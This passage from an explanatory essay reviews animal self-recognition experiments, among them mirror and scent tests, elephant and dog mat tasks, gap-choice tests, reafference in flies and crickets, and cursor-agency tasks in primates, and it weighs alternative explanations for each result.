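Kohda and colleagues think that most of the recorded failures are false negatives of this kind. They may be right about many of them, but if every failure can be explained away, no result could count against self-recognition in any species. Most of the obvious explanations also don't fit the macaque that failed after more than 2,400 hours with a mirror. Kohda and colleagues usefully suggest repeating the tests with marks that matter to the species.

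The last problem is the mirror itself. Animals rarely meet an upright reflecting surface in nature, and small details of the apparatus can change the result. Two elephants failed a mirror test in 1989, which Plotnik and colleagues attributed to a mirror they considered too small for an elephant. But in a study by Kopp and colleagues, more chimpanzees examined themselves in small mirrors than in a large one, possibly because a reflection that looks like a stranger is more frightening at full size.

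## Animal tests of smell, voice, body size and weight

A dog that ignores its reflection may still know its own smell, or know that it is too tall for a hole in a fence. Researchers have developed two kinds of tests that don't use a mirror. In one, they give an animal a signal from its own body, such as urine or a recorded call, and look for a response that other animals' signals don't produce. In the other, they set a problem that the animal can solve only by taking its own body into account, such as choosing an opening it can fit through or getting off an object it is trying to lift.

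### Dogs and their own scent

Dogs learn about each other from urine, and they sniff their own less than that of other dogs. Marc Bekoff reported this difference in 2001 for a single dog, by moving patches of urine-stained snow. Alexandra Horowitz's *Smelling themselves* (2017) used the behavior in an "olfactory mirror", a version of the mirror test in which the dog's own urine replaces the reflection and an added smell replaces the mark.

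Owners collected the urine, and an assistant put small amounts of it into tins with holes in their lids. The experimenter set three tins on the floor, with a decoy of water in the middle, and the dog had 30 seconds to explore them. Neither the experimenter nor the owner knew what was in the tins. Horowitz then used video to time how long the dog's nose stayed within ten centimetres of each tin.

The first experiment used 36 dogs that had taken classes in nosework, a sport in which dogs search for scents, because dogs without such practice often ignored the tins. The added smell came from a sliver of diseased spleen from a dog with cancer. Dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it contained the tissue. But they sniffed the tissue alone for about as long as the mixture, so they may have been interested only in the tissue.

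Horowitz therefore ran a second experiment with 12 dogs and a blander mark, cotton scented with anise oil. This time the dogs sniffed the mixture longer than either their plain urine or the anise alone. They showed no clear preference between plain urine and anise alone, though only eight dogs contributed to that comparison. The novelty of anise cannot by itself explain why they sniffed the mixture longer.

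### Why familiarity may be enough

A dog smells its own urine every day, so it could sniff it less than a stranger's simply because the smell is familiar, without connecting the smell with itself. One of Horowitz's comparisons fits this explanation well. Given a choice between their own urine and that of a dog they lived with, 13 dogs sniffed both for about the same time. Horowitz suggests that the housemate's odour was familiar in the same way as the dog's own.

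Familiarity could also explain the interest in the mixture. A well-known smell that has changed may interest a dog more than either the old smell or the new ingredient alone. A tin with two smells also has more to sniff. Adding anise to a housemate's urine would separate these possibilities from self-recognition. If dogs sniff the housemate's altered urine for just as long as their own, their interest does not depend on the smell being their own. Horowitz did not include this control but proposed it for future work.

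Tests that only compare an animal's own scent with another's have an even bigger problem. *How to maintain underground social relationships* describes such a test on amphisbaenians, which are burrowing reptiles. The researchers offered each animal a swab of its own scent three times and then a stranger's scent, and planned to count a rise in tongue-flicking at the stranger's scent as a sign of self-recognition. But three presentations in a row would make any scent familiar, so the rise would show only that the animal can tell the stranger's scent from the one it has just been smelling. It could do that even if the first scent came from another animal.

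Szabo and Ringler (2023) end the title of *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals* with the question "evidence towards self-recognition?" The caution is appropriate, because researchers don't agree on which response to expect. Lei (2023), in *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, summarises an experiment in which male gartersnakes flicked their tongues more at their own deposits than at those of littermates on the same diet, while females did not discriminate. Dogs, by contrast, sniff their own urine less than a stranger's. If either more or less interest in its own smell counts as a pass, passing shows that an animal can tell the smells apart, but not that it recognises one as its own.

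### Snakes and olive oil

Freiburger, Miller and Skinner (2024), in *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake*, ran the control that Horowitz's study lacked. They tested 36 Eastern gartersnakes and 18 ball pythons. They wiped each snake's belly with a damp cotton pad to collect the skin lipids that snakes leave behind as they crawl. For the mark, they used a little olive oil because neither the North American gartersnakes nor the African pythons were likely to know it.

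Each snake spent 20 minutes in a metre-long arena with a scented pad at each end. Depending on the trial, the pads carried the snake's own scent with and without oil, or its own oiled scent and the oiled scent of a snake it had met before. Freiburger and colleagues counted tongue-flicks, which snakes use to sample chemicals. They counted long flicks, in which the tongue waves up and down at least four times, separately from shorter ones.

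The gartersnakes gave more long flicks to their own oiled scent than to their own plain scent (Bayes factor 875), oil alone (354) or the oiled scent of the familiar snake (156). A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, and Freiburger and colleagues call anything above 150 very strong evidence. Adding oil to the familiar snake's scent made no clear difference to the gartersnakes' interest.

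This is better evidence than the dog tests provided. A snake that merely liked olive oil or was interested in mixtures would have no reason to prefer one oiled pad to the other. Familiarity is harder to rule out completely. A snake is always around its own scent but meets any companion's scent only some of the time, so a change in its own scent may stand out more because that scent is more familiar. The effect also appeared only in long flicks, not in short flicks or time spent near the pads, so the result needs repeating.

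The ball pythons showed no preference. The Bayes factor comparing their responses to their own scent with and without oil was 0.24, which means the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Noam Miller, one of the researchers, suggested to Tomorrow's World Today that social species may have more self-recognition, since gartersnakes gather in dens and ball pythons don't. Comparing two species can't establish that, because they differ in many other ways. The snakes' housing also differed in this laboratory, where the gartersnakes lived in groups and each python lived alone. The philosopher Johannes Brandl told the same outlet that some snakes may just be more inclined to interact with the experiment. That could explain the pythons' indifference, but not why the gartersnakes singled out their own scent.

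Roberto Cazzolla Gatti's *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* quotes a different objection to the dog experiment, made by Gallup and Anderson. If the dogs knew that the altered smell was their own, they should have sniffed themselves afterwards, much as a chimpanzee touches its marked brow. Horowitz reported no such self-sniffing. Cazzolla Gatti, who has a stake in the argument because he published an earlier sniff test, replies that he had already reported it in 2016.

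The comparison with the chimpanzee is not quite fair, because the dye is on the chimpanzee's brow but the anise is in the tin. A dog that understood this would have no need to check its body. Still, Gallup and Anderson have identified a weakness in the scent tests. An animal that uses a mirror to find a mark has to relate what it sees to a place on its own body, but a dog could do everything the scent tests measure without relating the smell to its body.

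### A sparrow's own song

The same plan works for sound. An experimenter plays an animal its own call, a neighbour's and a stranger's, and compares the reactions. Khvatov cites Akçay and Beecher, who reported in 2020 that song sparrows do not distinguish their own song from a stranger's.

A sparrow must hear its own song more often than almost any other, but it normally hears it while singing, when its brain has sent the commands and it can feel its body at work. A recording provides neither of these cues, and people often find recordings of their own voices strange for similar reasons. A territorial bird may also be sensible to treat any song it isn't singing as a rival's, even one that sounds very like its own.

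So the sparrow's failure doesn't show that it can't recognise its own voice as it sings. To test that, an experimenter would have to delay or distort what the singing bird hears and see whether it corrects itself. Khvatov counts such experiments as tests of agency instead of signal recognition, because they depend on whether the bird controls the sound.

### Standing on the problem

The body-as-obstacle task began with the psychologist Jean Piaget's observations of small children. An adult asks a toddler to hand over the blanket the toddler is sitting on. Children younger than 18 to 24 months don't get off the blanket and eventually give up. In a later version, Chris Moore and colleagues attached a mat to the back of a toy shopping cart, so that a child pushing the cart from behind stood on the mat and held the cart in place. Children who solved this efficiently were more likely to pass the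 mirror test, even after the researchers allowed for age.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted the task for 12 Asian elephants. Each elephant walked onto a rubber mat, picked up a stick and had to pass it to a person standing in front of it. A rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant could not pass the stick until it took its weight off the mat.

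One control condition tested whether elephants stepped off the mat out of habit. The stick was loose, so the elephant could hand it over from where it stood. A second tested whether a pull underfoot was enough to make the elephant step off. An experimenter tugged the mat by a rope while the elephant passed a stick from one side to the other.

| Condition | Average trials in which an elephant left the mat (of 48) | First session only (of 12) |
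|---|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 | 9.5 |
| Stick loose | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Mat tugged by an experimenter | 12.1 | 4.4 |

The difference is large and appeared in the first session. Six of the 12 elephants succeeded on their first trial. Dale and Plotnik compared the first session with a chance level of 50 per cent, which seems arbitrary, since nothing suggests that an elephant on a mat will step off half the time. The comparison with the loose stick is more informative because it shows that the elephants left the mat mostly when they needed to.

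Stepping off the mat doesn't show that the elephants knew why the stick was stuck. An elephant might shift its feet whenever something it pulls won't move, perhaps to get a better angle, and so free the mat by accident. Dale and Plotnik acknowledge this. They could have tested for it by holding the stick down with something other than the elephant, but they couldn't find an object heavy enough.

Dogs are weaker, so Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) could run this control in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*. Each dog stood on a mat, and its owner told it to hand over a toy. The researchers fixed the toy to the mat in the test condition and to the ground in the main control, where the dog met resistance but moving would not have helped.

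On the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 of 32 when the toy was attached to the ground. When the toy was attached to the mat, dogs also left sooner and more often kept the toy in their mouths. Lenkei and colleagues infer that these dogs were still trying to deliver the toy, whereas those that left when it was attached to the ground had usually given up. Only 5 of 49 dogs left the mat when the toy was loose, and the same number left when an experimenter gently tugged the mat.

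A toy pegged to the ground also moves less than one attached to a mat, so a dog gripping it may have been less free to walk off. The researchers therefore looked at when the dogs' hind feet left the mat, because a dog can move those without letting go of the toy. The hind feet left sooner in the test condition over all trials combined, but not in the first trials alone, so this answer to the objection depends partly on trials that took place after the dogs had had time to learn.

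A more basic difficulty is that the dogs may simply have learned, or quickly noticed, that pulling the toy moved the mat, and stepped off for that reason. Every dog tried to pick up the toy before it succeeded, and as it pulled, the mat's edge lifted and the dog felt the pull in its paws. The tugging control reproduced the feeling in the paws but not the dog's own pulling at the same moment, so it does not rule this out. Lenkei and colleagues think this sensitivity to the consequences of one's own action is part of what body awareness means, and it certainly is a kind of self-related information. But by Khvatov's standards, a correction after feedback is only suggestive, and strong evidence would be an animal that got off the mat before it pulled.

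### Openings that fit

Gap tests can show whether an animal decides in advance if it will fit through an opening. The simplest version offers a single opening. In *That dog won't fit*, a 2020 paper by the same Budapest group, dogs approached openings that were too small for them more slowly than ones that were large enough. They seem to have expected trouble before they reached the opening.

Pongrácz, Dobos and colleagues (2023), in *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle*, point out a limitation of this design. When there was only one opening, dogs walked up to it whether or not they could get through, and slowed down if they later decided against it. Outside a laboratory, dogs can often go round an obstacle. The 2023 experiment therefore let dogs choose between a shortcut through an opening and a detour, and their body size influenced which route they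 took. Route choice is a more useful measure than delay because a dog can be slow for many reasons, including a dislike of small openings.

Other species also choose openings that fit them. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* lists snakes, rats, ferrets and crows as well as dogs, and also mentions hermit crabs, which find shells of the right size. Cats are more selective about when they consider their size. They do so for low openings, according to a 2024 paper by Pongrácz.

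Flying animals have to adjust to a gap while moving. Budgerigars change how they fly to suit its width, and bumblebees turn sideways if it is too narrow to fly through head-on. Khvatov cites the bumblebee experiment, by Ravi and colleagues, as evidence that the bees perceive a space relative to their own size and form. Turning sideways helps only if a body is narrower in one direction than in another, so the bee's nervous system must in some way be adapted to its shape. But the turn could also be a fixed reaction to the sight of a narrow gap. Evidence that larger bees begin turning at wider gaps than smaller bees do would be stronger. Even then, the Gibsonian objection to the tortoise experiment would apply.

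How the experimenter arranges the gaps matters a great deal in choice tests. Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, explain the usual reasoning that animals aware of their size should choose bigger gaps when they can, adjust their posture as gaps shrink and hesitate before small ones. But an animal that just likes big holes would also choose bigger gaps. Training could matter too, because agility-trained dogs have had many chances to learn which obstacles they can get through.

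### Inspecting widely, then entering the right hole

Khvatov got more information from a choice test with reedfish, long and slender fish from Africa, by recording separately which opening the fish approached first and which one it first tried to push through. A simple count of successes would combine the two. First approaches were spread over several openings, but first attempts went to the one that the fish could fit through.

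The difference between the fish's first approach and its first attempt is enough to rule out some explanations. If the fish always preferred the left side, it should have approached and entered on the left. If it was following a scent trail through a particular hole, the trail should have drawn both its first approach and its first attempt. Something the fish found out near the openings changed its behaviour. Khvatov describes such decisions as near-field judgements, which a fish might make by touch or by sensing how the water moves around an edge.

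Learning from failure within a trial cannot explain the result either, because the fish makes its first attempt before it can get stuck. Memories of earlier trials could still explain it, so early trials and new arrangements of holes are important here, as in the tortoise example.

A preference for large holes needs a separate control. If only the largest of three openings lets the fish through, a fish that looks at all three and then swims into the largest will produce exactly Khvatov's pattern without using its own size. Finding that the fish spread out its first approaches doesn't rule this out, because a fish has to look at several holes before it can tell which is biggest.

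One way to rule out a strategy of always choosing the largest hole is to use a board like the tortoise's, where an adult can't get through the larger gap. Another is to make several holes passable. A fish using that strategy will still choose the largest, but a fish that judges whether it fits has no reason to insist on it. Khvatov mentions both contrasts and regards the absence of a largest-hole strategy as one sign of a strong result.

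The fish could still be following a rule about absolute size, such as "enter holes wider than three centimetres". Such a rule would work well for an individual fish, and if all the fish are the same size, no arrangement of holes can distinguish it from self-knowledge. Only a comparison of thin and thick fish at the same holes, like the comparison of juvenile and adult tortoises, can do that.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an attempt. Khvatov's line between gathering information and committing to a choice is blurred for a fish that explores by touch. A fish that inserts its head, feels the edges of the hole press on its sides and backs out has both inspected the hole and failed to get through it. If observers count this as inspection, some of what looks like foresight will be quick correction. The pattern is convincing to the extent that the fish rejects impassable holes before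 its body touches the edges.

### Weight and support

Weight is harder to see than width, and fewer experiments test it. The mat tasks are partly tests of weight, since the animal's own mass holds the mat down. In other tasks, an animal has to choose a platform, bridge or branch that will bear its weight. It might press a bridge with a forepaw or its snout, then either cross or look for something firmer.

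Avoiding the weaker bridge does not show that an animal knows its own weight. Many animals dislike surfaces that wobble, so a rat that backs away from a shaking plank could be reacting only to the shaking. As with the tortoise's width, experimenters can compare light and heavy animals on the same plank, or add a load to a light animal. If the loaded animal refused a plank it used to cross, before stepping on it and feeling it give, a fear of wobbling would not explain the refusal.

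Khvatov and colleagues concluded in 2021 that brown rats "may learn awareness of their body weight" from handling objects. If the rats learned this during the task, they could have arrived at the right behaviour through repeated failure and correction, which Khvatov's later criteria would rate below a correct first choice.

### Animals that fail with mirrors

According to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, researchers have also used mirrors to study four of the species that pass body tasks. Of these, only the Asian elephant showed signs of recognising itself.

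| Species | With a mirror | Without a mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | No sign of self-recognition | Lingers over its own altered scent, leaves the mat when it is the obstacle, slows down before openings that are too small |
| Rat | No sign of self-recognition | Chooses openings that fit, may learn to allow for its weight |
| Hooded crow | No sign of self-recognition | Chooses openings that fit |
| Asian elephant | One of three touched its mark | Leaves the mat when it is the obstacle |

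The first three species adjust their behaviour to facts about their own bodies, though they would have little or no selfhood if the mirror test measured selfhood in general. Lenkei and colleagues describe their results with dogs as the first indication that an animal can recognise its body as an obstacle without being able to recognise itself by sight.

Many researchers go further and infer that there is no single scale of selfhood. Khvatov divides self-representation into modules for size, weight, agency, appearance and one's own signals, and expects each species to have its own profile. Lenkei and colleagues also favour treating selfhood as a set of separate building blocks. Dale and Plotnik, however, think the mat and mirror tests may mark different points on one continuum.

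The table doesn't distinguish between them. On a single scale where body tasks are easier than mirror tasks, some animals would pass both, some only the body tasks, and some neither. Dogs, rats and crows would be in the middle group. A species that showed the reverse pattern would refute this, for instance one that finds marks in a mirror but cannot learn to choose a hole it fits through, even in a test suited to its senses. None of these four species does that. The cleaner wrasse, which passes the mark test, also seems to take its own size into account when assessing an opponent.

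Comparing individuals within a species could also help. If the same individuals tend to do well or badly on every test, even after researchers allow for age, eyesight and general problem-solving, a common ability becomes more plausible. Moore's toddlers tended to succeed with the cart if they passed the mirror test, which is some evidence for a common ability in people. Khvatov accepts that it would count against his model if scores on all the modules consistently rose and fell together.

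Because of this mismatch, the mirror test can't be used to measure the whole scale. A dog's lack of interest in mirrors doesn't show how well it represents its height. Similarly, ball pythons showed no special interest in their own altered scent, but they may still know which holes they can get into.

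## Animal tests of telling one's own actions from outside events

Every animal that moves changes what it senses. When a fly turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, just as it would if the fly sat still and its surroundings turned right. An animal that couldn't tell these two cases apart would keep reacting to its own movements as if something outside had caused them. Every nervous system that controls movement therefore needs a way to cope with these self-caused sensory changes, called reafference, and that makes reafference an obvious place to look for the beginnings of a sense of agency in animals.

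### A fly with its head upside down

The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published the classic experiment in 1950. When a striped drum rotates around a fly, the fly turns with it. Outside the laboratory, this reflex helps a fly hold its course when something pushes it round. Yet flies also turn freely of their own accord, even though they then see the scene move and the reflex should turn them back to their old heading.

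One explanation was that the nervous system switches the reflex off during voluntary movement. To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a drone fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that the left eye was on the right. The fly then turned against the drum instead of with it. If voluntary movement switched the reflex off, the fly should still have walked normally, but it walked in circles.

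Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the reflex stays on and that the nervous system subtracts the shift it expects. Suppose a voluntary turn normally moves the image by one unit. The efference copy predicts that unit, the nervous system subtracts it from the signal from the eyes, and nothing remains to trigger the reflex. With the head reversed, the signal from the eyes is minus one, the subtraction leaves minus two, and the reflex drives the fly further into its turn. They called this the reafference principle.

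The circling alone doesn't prove the subtraction, because a fly with reversed eyes, an always-active reflex and no efference copy would circle too. The argument also depends on the normal fly, which turns freely although its reflex is apparently still active. More direct evidence came in 2015, when Anmo Kim, James Fitzgerald and Gaby Maimon recorded from motion-sensitive neurons in flying fruit flies. During rapid voluntary turns, these cells received an input with the right sign and timing to counteract their response to the moving image.

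Roger Sperry, an American neurobiologist, reported a similar result in 1950. He surgically turned a fish's eye upside down, and the fish swam in circles. It kept circling after he removed the balance organs of its inner ear, so a disturbed sense of balance was not the cause. Sperry proposed that a command to move also sends a "corollary discharge" to the visual centres of the brain, which compensates for the expected shift in the image. Many biologists now use his term for any signal from motor to sensory areas, whether or not it carries a detailed prediction.

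### From the cricket's ear to the finch's song

Researchers have found the cell that carries the signal in crickets. A male field cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, and the song exceeds 100 decibels at his ears, which are on his front legs. Noise that loud could leave him less able to hear quieter sounds afterwards, such as a rival's song.

James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from inside auditory neurons while crickets sang, and reported in 2002 that inhibition reached these neurons with every chirp. To test whether the sound caused this inhibition, they removed one forewing from some crickets so that the insects made the singing movements silently. The inhibition still coincided with the movements. When the researchers played sounds to these crickets, the auditory neurons responded less during a silent chirp than between chirps.

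In 2006, Poulet and Hedwig identified a single neuron responsible for the effect. It fired in time with the cricket's song but did not respond to sound. When they injected current to make it fire in a resting cricket, it inhibited the auditory neurons.

This circuit turns down the cricket's hearing for the length of each chirp he makes, which muffles a rival's chirp arriving at that moment as well as his own. It doesn't compare anything, so the cricket copes with reafference without sorting sounds into his own and others'.

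Some animals predict particular signals and can learn new predictions. Curtis Bell showed this in 1981 in an African electric fish, which senses its surroundings by emitting electric pulses. He used a drug to silence the electric organ while the fish's brain went on sending it commands, and he delivered an artificial pulse after each command. The sensory cells' response to the pulse shrank within minutes. When Bell then left the pulse out, the cells responded to the command alone with roughly the opposite of their original response, because the fish had learned a negative image of what usually followed its own command.

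Mice can learn to suppress their response to arbitrary sounds that their own movements cause. In a study published in 2018, David Schneider, Janani Sundararajan and Richard Mooney let mice run on a treadmill that played a tone of one pitch in time with their movements. With experience, the auditory cortex responded less to that pitch during running, while it suppressed other pitches less. The mice also became better at detecting other tones while running. Unlike the cricket's neuron, this filter separates expected from unexpected sounds.

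People show a comparable effect, which depends on how closely movement and sensation agree. In an experiment that Georgie and colleagues describe, people moved a robot's arm with their left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right hand. The touch tickled more the longer it was delayed or the more the experimenters altered its path. The brain evidently discounts self-made touch by degrees, depending on how well the touch matches the movement.

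An animal can also use a mismatch between the feedback it expects and the feedback it gets to change its next action. In 2009 Samuel Sober and Michael Brainard fitted Bengalese finches with miniature headphones that played the birds' own song back to them at a slightly wrong pitch as they sang. The finches gradually shifted their pitch in the opposite direction, and they returned to their usual pitch after the error stopped. They would have no reason to alter their own singing if their brains treated the sound as another bird's.

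### Reafference as the origin of the self

In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (2021), Gáspár Jékely, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Fred Keijzer argue that much early sensing responded to the consequences of the animal's own actions, because almost anything a moving animal does affects its senses. This gives reafference a much larger role than it has in the usual accounts of the first nervous systems, which begin with an animal that senses something outside and reacts to it.

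An animal's own actions can change what it senses, an effect called reafference, in two ways. In translocational reafference, the whole animal moves, which changes the light, water flow or pull of gravity on its sensors. In deformational reafference, the body changes shape, as when a contracting muscle stretches a sensor inside it. An animal can use both kinds of signal without subtracting them from its sensory input. For instance, a larva that spins as it swims can find the direction of a light from how the brightness rises and falls with each turn.

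Such signals help to coordinate a many-celled body so that it senses and acts as a single unit. Jékely and his co-authors call this form of organisation the "body-self". They think that corollary discharge was added later and that reafferent sensing does not require it.

One objection is that cancelling a predictable signal doesn't require representing a self. A speakerphone removes its loudspeaker's sound from what its microphone picks up so that the caller doesn't hear an echo. It keeps a copy of the signal sent to the loudspeaker, estimates how that signal will sound in the room, subtracts the estimate, and adjusts it if some echo remains. Few people would say that the phone represents itself. The cricket's neuron does even less, since its activity need only signal that a chirp is under way.

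This objection is strong against anyone who infers a sense of agency from the presence of an efference copy alone. It is weaker against the evolutionary argument, because the body-self is a way of being organised and doesn't have to be represented anywhere. But this gives "self" a very undemanding meaning. A biologist could accept the whole history of sensing that Jékely and his co-authors propose and call its result a well-coordinated body instead of a self, and none of the recordings from flies, fish or crickets would count against that wording.

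Under Khvatov's stricter definition of self-representation, an animal must use the difference between its own actions and outside events as a variable in a task. The fly and the cricket only need this difference to keep their senses working. A better test would require the animal to use it in a new way, such as pressing a lever to indicate which of two events it caused.

### Rats and pigeons that classify their own behaviour

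In 1974 Richard Beninger and colleagues sounded a signal while a rat was washing its face, rearing up, walking or keeping still. Each behaviour was matched to one of four levers, and the rat earned a reward only by pressing the lever for what it had just been doing. Rats learned this, so they could use information about their current behaviour to guide a response that had no natural connection with it. However, the task didn't test whether they could tell what they had caused.

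In 1978, Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell the effects of their own actions from outside events. A pigeon pecked at a lit key, and sometimes the light went out, either because of one of the bird's pecks or because a computer turned it off regardless of what the bird was doing. The pigeon then chose between two other keys, one for each cause. The birds usually chose correctly, and they favoured one answer more when Killeen increased the reward for it.

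The simplest explanation is that the pigeons used timing. A peck probably caused the light to go out if both happened at the same instant, but not if the light went out between pecks. Timing is a sensible way to detect one's own effects, and people rely on it too. But a pigeon could solve the task just by being sensitive to short intervals, without having a sense of agency.

### Chimpanzees and the second cursor

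A moving cursor makes the problem harder, because the animal has to follow the relation between its hand and the screen over several seconds. Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga of Kyoto University used one in *The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2011), adapting a test of agency for people with schizophrenia.

Three adult female chimpanzees learned to roll a trackball to steer a white cursor into a target. According to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*, the experimenters sometimes lay on the floor to get the animals to notice the trackball. In the test, two identical cursors appeared. The chimpanzee controlled one, and the computer moved the other by replaying her own movements from an earlier game. At the end of the round, she had to touch the cursor she had controlled, and a correct choice earned her a bit of apple or a raisin.

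Live Science puts the chimpanzees' accuracy at 99 per cent, while Banguet and Hood (2011), in *I control therefore I am*, say that each of the three scored above 90 per cent. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so the chimpanzees were not guessing on either figure. The choice of decoy is the best feature of the design. Both cursors moved as that particular chimpanzee would move them when playing the game, so she could not identify the one she controlled by its style of movement.

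The chimpanzees might still have identified the cursor they controlled by some visible difference in how it moved. For example, a cursor under live control could react to the other cursor or head more directly for the current target. Kaneko and Tomonaga therefore ran some trials in which the trackball had no effect. One cursor replayed movements that the chimpanzee had once controlled, and the other replayed an old decoy. A chimpanzee that judged by appearance should still have picked the formerly controlled cursor, while one that needed live control would have had no basis for choosing. They concluded from this comparison that simple associative responses could not explain the chimpanzees' success.

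In a last experiment, with only the most skilful chimpanzee, the researchers delayed the cursor's response to the trackball or tilted its direction of movement. Her performance fell, which suggests that she had been using both the timing and the direction of the movement. According to Live Science, she did worse than random guessing when the disturbances were slight. If so, she wasn't merely confused, because a confused animal should choose the decoy about half the time. The decoy, which replayed an undisturbed game, may have looked more like her usual cursor than her own did. Results from one animal can't establish this, but it would fit an animal that compares what it sees with what its movements normally produce.

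Kaneko thought the result also pointed to a difference between species, since people tend to pay little attention to some of the disturbances that upset the chimpanzee. Kaneko and Tomonaga (2010) had already found another difference in *Relative contributions of kinematical information and goal representation*, which gave chimpanzees and people two targets and let them steer a cursor to either. Chimpanzees took longer to find their own cursor when the decoy was heading for the target they had chosen, but people did not. The chimpanzees seem to have relied more on where a cursor was going and less on exactly how it moved.

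Knowing that one did something might involve monitoring at two levels. *Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring* (Kaneko and Tomonaga, 2012) distinguishes a lower level, which checks movements against sensations, from a higher one, which checks results against the goal of the action. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's comparator belongs to the lower level. A chimpanzee that judges whether she controls a cursor partly by whether it goes where she wants must be using more than such a comparator, although relying on the goal also leads her into mistakes that people avoid.

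Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, studied *agency* in a different sense, testing whether chimpanzees treat something on a screen as an agent in its own right. The chimpanzees reacted more strongly to competitors shaped like animals, but whether a competitor moved by itself made no significant difference. Recognising another agent is a separate ability from registering one's own control, so the result provides little evidence about the minimal self.

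### Monkeys and a decoy that half obeys

The psychologist Justin Couchman tried the cursor test on rhesus monkeys, which usually fail the mark test. In his experiment, reported in *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys* (2012), four male monkeys and 40 students moved a cursor with a joystick while a distractor partly matched their movements. Because the distractor also moved when the joystick did, subjects had to notice which cursor followed the joystick more closely.

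The monkeys picked out their own cursor more often than expected by chance. The Conversation's *Monkeys know their actions have effects* quotes Couchman's view that monkeys, like people, "have some understanding of self agency". University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) calls the study the first of its kind in a species that had not passed a critical test of self-recognition. Beating chance is a modest standard, though, and doesn't show how often the monkeys mistook the decoy cursor for their own.

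Couchman's second experiment, which he describes in Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up*, tested six monkeys and 40 undergraduates with a more varied decoy cursor. Sometimes the decoy partly followed the joystick, sometimes it moved at random, and sometimes it moved exactly opposite to the subject's movements. Both species could distinguish their own actions from the opposite and random ones. The opposite cursor is the most interesting case because it depends on the subject's hand as completely as the real one does. An animal that detected only this dependence would have no grounds for rejecting the decoy. To tell the two cursors apart, the animal must expect its own to move in a particular direction.

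Couchman designed the cursor task, in which an animal must pick out its own cursor, to require both monitoring and identification. He argues in Pacific Standard that other tests keep these separate. An animal that touches a mark on its head reports directly on its body but not necessarily on its mind, while an animal that declines a difficult question may be monitoring its own mind but doesn't report directly on itself.

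That probably claims more than the task shows. A monkey must monitor how its hand movements relate to what happens on the screen, and it has information about those movements from proprioception and the efference copy. Its choice does not show that it also monitors a mental intention, as a person might by thinking "I meant that one to go left".

### Using a control signal and judging that one is in control

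An animal could produce most of these results by following a simple rule, such as "touch the cursor that goes where my hand pushes it". To follow this rule, the animal must compare its movement with the effect and use that comparison in a trained response, whereas the signal in the cricket only turns down its hearing. But the animal may treat the match as just another feature that marks the rewarded choice, as a colour might. To judge that it is in control, it would have to recognise what different cases of self-causation have in common and distinguish being in control from succeeding.

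Researchers who study people can ask them about control and success separately. *Explicit Agency in Patients with Cervical Dystonia* describes a task in which players use a mouse to catch falling crosses and avoid falling circles. After each round, they rate how much control they had over the cursor and, on another scale, how well they did. *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia* lists ways of disturbing the game: random delays between mouse and cursor, a fixed lag of half a second, and a "magic" condition, which secretly makes the crosses easier to catch. The magic condition improves the score without improving control, so a player who is judging control should not raise both ratings.

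Researchers could adapt this for animals by first training a chimpanzee to choose one symbol after rounds in which she had full control and another after rounds in which she had little, with hits equally common in both. They could then introduce rounds with assisted hits. If she still chose the symbol for little control after a high-scoring round, success alone could not explain her choice. Delaying the cursor is a weaker test because it also causes misses.

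Another approach tests whether animals discover, without being taught, that their own control matters. Smith, Church and colleagues, in *Launch! Self-Agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, had people and rhesus macaques learn by trial and error to classify launches on a screen. The people received minimal instructions, which never mentioned agency, and afterwards described how they had classified the launches. Those who didn't mention their own agency rarely did better than chance. Among those who mentioned it, accuracy depended heavily on the timing of the launch relative to their button-press. The monkeys' accuracy depended on timing in much the same way.

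Smith and colleagues cautiously conclude that some animals may use self-agency as a cue. The matching pattern is suggestive because in people it appeared only in those who said they had thought about what they were causing. But people who hadn't found the solution couldn't have shown this pattern, whatever the solution was. A monkey that had learned the rule "a launch just after a press goes in this category" would also do worse when the timing became ambiguous. The study is therefore good evidence that monkeys can find the control signal for themselves, but weaker evidence about how they understand it.

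People can also assess their own judgements of control. In *New measures of agency from an adaptive sensorimotor task* (Wang, Rajananda and colleagues, 2020), subjects distinguish a stimulus that their cursor influences from one that moves at random, then make a judgement about that decision. The chimpanzee and monkey experiments correspond to the first judgement. An animal could do very well at it without being able to assess how reliable its choice was.

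Comparisons between species need care because all these tests depend on skill with a device. *Video-task acquisition in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1996) compared seven animals of each species as they learned to steer a cursor with a joystick. The two species took a similar number of trials to grasp the task but differed when the criterion was motor performance. A clumsy animal moves the cursor less predictably, so it has a weaker signal to detect even if its sense of agency is as good as another animal's.

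Changing the equipment would also help to show what the animal has learned. Suppose a monkey has learned to pick out the cursor that its joystick controls. The experimenter then gives it a pedal that changes the pitch of one of two sounds, lets it get used to the pedal, and asks the same question with the same pair of answer symbols. A rule about cursors wouldn't help the monkey here, so if it chose correctly on the first few trials, before rewards could teach it the new answer, it would have carried over something closer to "the one I am making happen".

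## Body-ownership illusions in monkeys, mice and octopuses

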